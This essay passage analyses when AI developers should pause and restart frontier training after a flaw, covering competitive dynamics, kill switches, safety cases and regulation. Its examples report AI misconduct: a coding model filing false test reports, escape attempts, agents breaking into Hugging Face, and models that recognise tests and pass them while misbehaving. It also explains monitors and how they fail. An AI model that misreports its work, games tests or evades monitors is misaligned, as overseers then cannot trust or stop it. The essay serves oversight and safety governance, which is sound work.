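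The Columbian reports that an independent review later criticised the FAA for relying on subjective judgements rather than data. The FAA had calculated 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths, figures far more precise than the assumption behind them. It could have tested that assumption, probably within weeks, by putting ordinary crews in a simulator. Instead, Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, treated a systemic fault as a local one. In February 2019 he told members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off" and attributed it to the pilots' poor performance.

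Boeing also had commercial reasons to avoid the safer options. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not fly the 737 MAX and the previous model interchangeably. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing's aim of avoiding simulator training had limited some of the aircraft's safety features. In January 2020, after both crashes, Boeing recommended simulator training for all 737 MAX pilots.

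The FAA was also wrong about the delay. It expected a repair within about seven months of its risk estimate, but the aircraft did not return to service for nearly two years, partly because the second crash led to much closer scrutiny. An AI developer may be just as wrong about how long a redesign will take, and it has much less evidence to base its estimates on than aviation regulators, who have decades of accident records and know the size of the fleet.

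### What happens if rivals keep going

A developer that stops also has to consider what its competitors will do in the meantime. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among AI developers that progress may soon need to slow, but that any company slowing down alone would put itself at too great a disadvantage. In the prisoner's dilemma of the title, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they cooperated.

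Suppose two developers have similar flaws. Redesigning causes a delay that costs a developer 300 units. If it patches instead, it expects the remaining risk to cost it 350 units and its rival 150, since an accident at one company can bring lawsuits and public distrust to both. If only one of them redesigns, it loses 200 units of business to the other. The table shows the total cost to one developer.

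| | Its rival redesigns | Its rival patches |
|---|---|---|
| The developer redesigns | 300 | 650 |
| The developer patches | 150 | 500 |

Patching saves the developer 150 units whatever its rival does. Since the same is true for the rival, both patch and each loses 500 units, although each would have lost only 300 if both had redesigned.

This result depends on how much business moves to the rival. If a developer would lose less than 50 units of business by redesigning alone, it would do better to redesign regardless of what its rival did. The claim that nobody can afford to stop alone is therefore much weaker for a short stop than for a long one.

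Anthropic provided a partial test in November 2026, when it postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October.

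A six-week pause would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only an eighth to a quarter of Amodei's estimated lead over China. An American developer that pauses briefly therefore mostly loses ground to other American companies, which are the easiest for it to coordinate with because they operate under the same laws. Anthropic's decision is evidence that a company can manage a six-week delay on its own. But the company postponed only one stage of development, and outsiders can't tell whether the model would otherwise have been ready for pre-training in November.

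Developers also argue, less selfishly, that a careful company should not let a careless one take the lead. Anthropic argues that democracies, not authoritarian governments, must lead in AI. This concern is reasonable, but its weight depends on how likely a pause is to change who leads.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a careless rival will lead, and a 2% chance of disaster if it does. If the careful developer leads with a patched model, the chance of disaster is 0.67%, which makes the overall risk about 1.07%. A redesign would cut the 0.67% to 0.2%, but the delay would make the rival more likely to lead. The redesign would still reduce the overall risk unless it raised the rival's chance of leading above 48%.

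A delay of a few weeks is unlikely to make much difference, but a year's delay might. A shorter delay could also matter if AI systems were improving their successors so quickly that a small lead kept growing.

Critics of the argument from competition object that developers could use it to justify any risk, because they nearly always have a rival close behind. The argument also depends on the developer being safer than its rivals, and a serious flaw is evidence against that. If the careful developer's patched model carried the same 2% risk as its rival's, the redesign could not increase the overall risk, however much it helped the rival.

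Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a company can create the competitive pressure it complains about. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which other companies copy one company's responsible practices. Mowshowitz replies that by staying at the front Anthropic also pushes others to build more powerful AI, and that it could set the same example from second place. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei's concern is sincere but observes that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

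Competitive pressure could keep a model in use even after its developer has caught it trying to escape. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued this in a 2024 post, *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?*, and Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* advises planning for the possibility that developers will knowingly deploy scheming models. The pauses of 2026 show that companies will sometimes stop briefly after catching misbehaviour, but none lasted long enough to test whether a company would give up its lead.

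### Stopping together

In the table, two developers that agreed to redesign would each save 200 units. Alaga and Schuett proposed a way to organise such an agreement in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain research and development and notify the others, which would pause related work. They would resume after they had analysed the capability, put precautions in place and met agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rely on public pressure, a formal agreement, a shared auditor or a legal requirement.

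Alaga and Schuett designed their scheme for dangerous capabilities, which rival models often acquire at about the same time. A flaw caused by one company's grader may not exist elsewhere, so stopping the whole industry over it would be wasteful. Notifying other developers would still be useful. Anthropic and OpenAI both discovered in 2026 that their graders had accidentally been reading models' reasoning, and each could look for the error without stopping work.

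Any agreement to pause also needs enforcement. In the example, a developer could save 150 units by secretly breaking the agreement. If inspectors caught 60% of violations, the penalty would have to exceed 250 units to deter it. Amodei's first proposal is to embed outside evaluators with employee-like access in each company, partly so that others can check whether the company keeps its commitments. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but Karpf objects that they are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Voluntary evaluators might raise the chance of detecting a violation, but they couldn't impose a penalty.

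Competition law is another obstacle, because it generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Alaga and Schuett recognised this problem in 2023, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption to begin work on independent evaluators and shared safety standards. An agreement on when to train or release models would probably carry more legal risk.

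Employees had asked the US government to prepare for coordination before Amodei's essay appeared. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes intense pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. It asks the government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down immediately, which may help explain why so many employees signed.

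In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked AI companies to act themselves. Their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), argues that a coordinated slowdown is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe caused by developers rushing ahead of safety work.

International coordination looked harder. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Neither response suggests that the two countries were close to an agreement. But these responses don't prevent American companies, which are each other's closest competitors, from coordinating.

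Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety movement's concrete demands would affect the AI race with China by perhaps 1–2%, compared with America's tenfold advantage in computing power. The estimate covers proposed safety rules, not a long pause by America alone. The article adds that most people who want to stop AI development entirely want a mutual pause that includes China.

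In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei called a full pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. His reasons were that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe this was not possible, although in February the company had weakened its formal commitment to pause.

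He proposed instead that the law require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. Anthropic has introduced a 14-day version of this rule for itself, with an exception for safety research. If only companies that find a flaw have to pause, admitting to one can put them behind their competitors. A fixed waiting period avoids this because every company has to wait. Sixty days would also be enough for the 36-day investigation in the earlier example, if the developer used the time to look for faults.

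Some critics consider even this too much. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large companies can absorb the cost of regulation more easily than new competitors can. It also notes that in 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was research director, withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, over fears of misuse that now look exaggerated. That is a fair warning about false alarms, but OpenAI was predicting misuse, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had already caused harm. The point about large companies is stronger, and lawmakers could address it by applying the waiting period only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic does with its own rule.

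Two other critics, Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. A permanent ban makes sense if no redesign could reduce the risk enough, because a delay would then only postpone the harm. Amodei's proposal is worthwhile only if developers can use the extra time to make AI safer.

The coding model's developer could stop for two weeks and compare graders without settling this dispute. If the comparison pointed to a training method that its rivals also used, the developer would have much more reason to seek an agreement with them, because the redesign could take months and their models would probably have the same fault.

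## Who decides to stop, and what must be shown before work resumes?

If the hypothetical coding model's developer stopped for two weeks to compare graders, someone would have to order the stop and later end it. At the largest AI companies, executives make both decisions.

### Who can halt work inside a company

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are adequate and makes recommendations, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions. Under OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. The agreement mentions releases, so it is less clear that the committee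 could stop a training run.

On-call staff can act much faster than a committee. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, they should pause any activity that triggers a serious alert unless they can show the alert is false. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a better tool that the company gave them in November 2026. Every research job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing any output for that job. If a person or a monitoring model cancels the job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds, without any action by the job itself. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that the research program may keep running but gets nothing more from the model.

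Control Room also blocks all output if the service itself fails. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this protection covered frontier research at launch and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other work within days.

In September, an automatic stop failed at OpenAI and a run continued for two and a half hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company as saying that the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". A faster switch solves only part of that problem, because the person who acknowledged the alert needed clear authority to end the run as well as the means to do it.

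According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic's policy in 2025 left these decisions to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, and sent high-risk cases to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. The same post quotes Google DeepMind's rule that when a model reaches an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies", including its AGI Safety Council, review and approve a response plan. The plan may include a halt, but the rule doesn't require one.

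### What the companies' frameworks require

Most of the companies' formal rules concern dangerous capabilities, so they apply only indirectly to a model that behaves badly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, comes closer to dealing with flaws. OpenAI may not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection. After a safety incident, its staff must look for the root cause and then work towards a longer-term solution. The framework covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, but it leaves out much of what happens in training.

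The framework also requires OpenAI to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. Listing those conditions could be very useful in deciding when to stop. If the coding model's developer had written that the model's safety depended on accurate test reports, it would know as soon as it found false ones that its justification no longer held.

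But the company still judges what is "acceptable", and competition can influence that judgement. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that doing so doesn't increase the overall risk. OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

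Anthropic made a larger concession to competition in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would become less able to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

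Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Time that he worried about the loss of fixed thresholds. Without a threshold to trigger a pause, the danger may rise gradually, with no obvious moment to stop. The new condition for pausing is also hard to meet. Amodei has said that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would seldom have the lead that would oblige it to pause.

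Anthropic's policy no longer obliged it to pause in the same way, but it still halted some work that summer and delayed pre-training in November. This suggests that a company can stop for a few weeks without a formal pledge. The pledge mattered more for a situation that hasn't yet arisen, in which adequate safeguards might take a year to develop and the company would lose its position by stopping.

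### What the law adds

The European Union has the most direct legal power over a flawed model. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce these requests with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

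A withdrawal would take the model off the European market, but the developer could still use it internally. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the Act isn't explicit about whether its duties cover internal use. The power is therefore much better suited to flaws in a released product than to flaws that engineers find during training.

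California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use of AI models. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also review whether their safeguards are adequate when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively themselves. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

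However, Delaney and colleagues point out that the law sets no minimum standard for the plan. A company can be penalized for failing to pause under certain conditions only if it promised to do so. This makes such a promise more credible, but also gives companies a reason not to make one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its provisions on these plans are nearly identical to California's. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers removed that prohibition from the final text. It would have been the clearest legal ground for keeping a flawed model off the market.

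Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they follow their plans, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. An auditor could discover that a company had ignored its own rule for pausing, but with annual audits, this might happen many months after the company had resumed work.

Officials can also ask a court to intervene under older laws. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until OpenAI had guardrails approved by a third party. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi was unsure whether the lawsuit had merit and noted that some people on Twitter doubted it on First Amendment grounds. A judge might also struggle to decide what technical evidence would be enough to lift such an order.

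### A safety case for restarting training

OpenAI published guidelines on that kind of evidence on 28 September 2026, while its frontier training was paused. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally these would amount to safety cases, a goal OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". It doubts that developers can make safety cases for AI training as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody predicted.

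A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller claims that people can check. For the coding model, the broad claim might be that training can resume without producing another model that misreports its work. The developer would then have to support several narrower claims:

- The old grader caused the false reports, because a copy of the model trained with a different grader did not make them.
- The new grader compares each report with the test log.
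- Training will restart from a checkpoint saved before the false reports began.
- If the false reports return, monitors will detect them and staff will be able to stop the run.

If one of these claims fails, everyone can see which part of the argument needs fixing. The case applies only to its stated use, so an argument for training the model in a sealed sandbox doesn't justify releasing it to customers.

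*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended safety cases for development as well as deployment, and counted fine-tuning and adding safeguards as development. By that definition, a developer would need to justify a patch too. This is sensible, since a patch can hide the flaw it was meant to remove.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, gives the most detailed account of OpenAI's guidelines. After the training team writes its case, someone from another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent that includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond to the dissent. A critic of the coding model's case might point out that the new grader can check reports only on tasks that produce a log, and ask what will stop the model from misreporting other work.

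Senior leaders then review the case, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. OpenAI's internal oversight bodies can read the documents, and auditors should have enough access to check them. The company should have a plan for immediately pausing every run that relies on the case if someone discovers a problem that undermines it, such as a new security weakness.

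How much protection do several vetoes provide? Suppose each leader has a 60% chance of recognising a bad case, and a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good one. If three leaders judge independently:

chance that all three miss a bad case = 0.4³ = 6.4%

chance that at least one blocks a good case = 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

Five independent reviewers would miss a bad case only 1% of the time but would block a good one about 41% of the time. thezvi would like to give vetoes to board members and technical staff as well, so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management. That could be more valuable than one would expect from the change in numbers. Three executives who read the same document and face the same launch date are likely to make the same mistakes, so their three vetoes may be little better than one. An engineer who has worked on the run may know something the document leaves out.

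OpenAI also wants the leaders who run training to be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the safety case seriously, but it could also tempt them to classify an incident as minor. Someone whose review doesn't depend on the incident's severity should therefore assign it.

thezvi has a broader worry about any document that works through a list of known risks, because it can be complete by its own standard and still omit the one that matters. A dissent helps only if its author thinks of the missing risk. For this reason, a developer needs containment and monitoring that would still be useful if part of the safety case were wrong.

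### Investigating the flaw

Under the guidelines, researchers should also look for the cause of a serious misalignment incident. They can use targeted ablations, removing one part of the training to see whether the behaviour changes, or resampling, running the model again from the same point. Employees can apply to see the original transcripts and samples from the misaligned model. OpenAI should tell affected outsiders as soon as possible, and when the investigation ends it should publish its findings and the changes it has made.

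The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants to store agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter, such as write-once storage. Otherwise, a capable agent or a careless employee could change the record that investigators rely on.

A flawed model may also have affected other models by generating their training data or grading their answers. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes OpenAI's proposal to make all such uses easy to trace, so that engineers can remove their effects. Quarantining the coding model would not be enough if it had already written thousands of training examples for its successor.

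Researchers need a way to start an investigation. Under a separate framework that OpenAI introduced on 16 September, they report misalignment to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company also intends to disclose incidents even before it has finished investigating or fixing them. Early disclosure makes it harder for a company to resume work quietly, but the same leaders still decide which reports to investigate.

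thezvi identifies a gap in what counts as an incident. He wants a model's attempt to do something prohibited to count even when a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. This is a good suggestion, because counting only successful attempts would make a model with a serious flaw look safer each time engineers improved its sandbox.

### Different evidence at each stage

The September guidelines cover only RL training. In November, OpenAI described how its reviews continue as a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. During training, OpenAI relies most on sandboxing and monitoring, because it can't yet be confident that the model is aligned. As a model gains access to company systems or customers' computers, its own behaviour matters more.

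OpenAI's approach helps explain why it could resume training in October after improving mainly its containment and monitoring. If the sandbox is good enough, a model that sometimes tries to escape may be safe to train, even though it isn't safe to release. But continuing RL with an unchanged grader could strengthen the model's tendency to escape. A developer should therefore require some evidence about what causes the escape attempts before it resumes training, and much stronger evidence about the model's behaviour before it moves to the next stage.

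The November post makes a safety review a condition for advancing. Decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, but the post doesn't specify which ones must be. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports, however, that OpenAI's systems require every research job in which a model acts as an agent to link to an approved safety case. This prevents staff from skipping the safety case but doesn't improve its argument.

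### What a clean test can show

Part of the evidence for restarting will usually be a test in which the repaired model makes no mistakes. Suppose engineers give the coding model 3,000 tasks and find no false reports. If the true rate of false reports is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 3/n limit mentioned earlier is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

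p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 3,000 trials, the engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. If customers use the model a million times a day, that could still mean up to about 1,000 false reports a day.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Possible failures in a million uses a day |
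|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower than the limit, or even zero. But anyone who claims that failures are rarer than one in a million needs about 3 million trials without a failure, or a different kind of evidence.

The result is also easy to overstate. If the 3,000 trials consist of 100 tasks repeated 30 times each, and the model tends to behave the same way each time it sees a task, the engineers have closer to 100 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 3%. The limit also rises if the detector misses some false reports. If it recognises only 80% of them, 3,000 trials with none detected give a limit of about 0.125%.

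Repeating the test until the model passes is worse. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. If engineers run the test up to ten times, making a small change after each failed test that doesn't lower the failure rate, the chance that the model passes at least once is about 40%. A developer should decide in advance how many tests it will run and report the results of all of them.

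Even a perfectly conducted test covers only the situations it samples. The overall failure rate is:

(share of use like the tests × failure rate there) + (share of use unlike the tests × failure rate there)

Suppose the 3,000 tasks resemble 95% of what customers do. The engineers have an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate for that part, but they have no trials from the other 5%, where the failure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. In the worst case, the overall rate would be about 5.1%, or 51,000 failures in a million uses. Testing another 3,000 tasks of the same kind would halve the 0.1% limit but would not reduce the uncertainty about the other 5%.

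This is why conditional misalignment is troublesome. The model that gave bad answers about fishing trips could have passed many questions about road trips. A model that can recognise tests may pass them and still misbehave in nearly all ordinary use. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track this ability to recognise tests and set a level at which it blocks further work, according to The Indian Express. If a model crosses that level, its clean test results shouldn't count for much in a safety case.

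Engineers can narrow the gap by drawing test tasks at random from real work. They can also restart gradually, letting the model do a small share of its usual jobs while people compare its reports with the logs. Both methods take more effort than a standard test suite, but the resulting bound applies to the work people want the model to do.

### What outsiders could check

All of this evidence comes from the company that wants to resume work. Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders can't properly judge internal monitoring or security by testing a finished model through its public interface. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could check this evidence from inside. On-site inspection is already common in banking, nuclear power and meat production.

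METR carried out the first assessment of this kind in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site at OpenAI. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Both assessments were useful, but neither gave outsiders the access needed to confirm that a company was ready to restart.

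Charnock and colleagues therefore want the assessments to be continuous, with a public report at least every quarter. Evaluators should be able to see anything they ask for unless the company gives a specific reason for refusing. The company could remove sensitive details from a report but not unfavourable conclusions. If it failed to deal with a serious concern, the evaluators could take the matter to its board or a similar body, and eventually to a government.

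Evaluators may see trade secrets, their findings may expose the company to lawsuits, and staff must spend time helping them. The proposed precautions are to vet evaluators, limit what they can take away and make them wait before they join a competitor. These seem manageable, given that banks and nuclear operators already deal with inspectors. A harder problem is that the evaluators would have no power to stop a restart. They could warn the board or the public, but the company could resume work while people argued about the warning.

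Delaney and colleagues recommend that a developer write a risk report whenever it begins to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and argue in it that this use is safe. For misbehaviour by the model itself, the report would examine whether the model has the means to cause harm, shows signs of a motive, and has access that gives it an opportunity.

| | What a report on the coding model might contain |
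|---|---|
| Means | How well it writes software, and whether it can hide its reasoning |
| Motive | False test reports, reward hacking, and results from probes |
| Opportunity | Which code it can change, and who or what checks its work |

OpenAI's safety cases focus on whether a training run should continue, while these reports cover what a model could do once employees rely on it. A developer that found a serious flaw would need both a safety case and a report before resuming training and internal use. The reports would also give embedded evaluators specific claims to investigate, without which a small team could spend weeks deciding where to look.

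On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared standards under which developers would show they have sufficient safeguards before building models beyond agreed levels of capability, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The requirements for the first level would focus on whether people can reliably monitor the model. To define the levels, OpenAI suggests combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other evaluations.

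The Greek technology site InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits. OpenAI has published its own models' progress on perplexity, but the figures come from the company's internal code and outsiders can't verify them. The company has separately proposed international standards, which it said would not automatically create licensing or mandatory approval, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. If governments adopted both ideas as they stand, companies would share a definition of adequate evidence but still decide for themselves whether they had met it.

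### A checklist for restarting

These rules, proposals and past failures suggest five conditions for resuming work after a serious flaw. No company has adopted them as a set.

| Condition | What would satisfy it | Basis | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified the cause | An experiment in which changing the suspected cause changes the behaviour | 卜, on OpenAI's guidelines for investigations | Partly met: OpenAI traced some of the July misbehaviour to its training |
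| The developer has changed the cause | New data, rewards or procedures, with training repeated from before the flaw arose | OpenAI's commitment to address root causes | Met in some cases, such as the dataset that Anthropic restored for Claude Opus 4 |
| The model has passed held-out tests | Clean results on new tasks from ordinary work, using detectors that played no part in the repair | Cundy and Gleave's advice on detectors, and the limits of clean tests | No company has publicly shown this for a restart |
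| Staff have tested the stop mechanism | Unannounced drills on live runs, including the human decision to stop | OpenAI's September failure; CIOL on the lack of independent results | Partly met: OpenAI reports a 35-second limit, which no outsider has confirmed |
| Outsiders can verify the other four | Access before the restart, and freedom to publish what they find | Charnock and colleagues | No company yet meets this |

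A developer can easily appear to meet the second condition without meeting it. After withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it hoped to use the same base model for further RL, thezvi reports. That plan would be reasonable if the deception and overreach came from the last round of RL, but not if they came partly from pre-training. OpenAI would need to run the experiment in the first row to find out which is true.

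For the coding model, the first four conditions would probably take weeks to meet. Engineers would train two copies with different graders, return to an early checkpoint, and test the result on real programming jobs they had set aside. They would also cancel a live run without warning to see whether the software stopped and whether the person on duty knew they were allowed to stop it. An outside evaluator could check the grader comparison in a few days if the company had saved the logs and both copies.

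The main objection to strict conditions is that they may discourage people from stopping at all. If a pause can't end until the company has met all five conditions, an engineer has a strong reason to decide that an alert is false. Companies can reduce this pressure by matching the conditions to the reason for the stop. An on-call engineer who halts a run over an unexplained alert should be able to restart it as soon as someone shows that the alert was wrong. The full list should apply only once investigators have confirmed a serious flaw, and the engineer who stopped the run shouldn't have to justify the delay.
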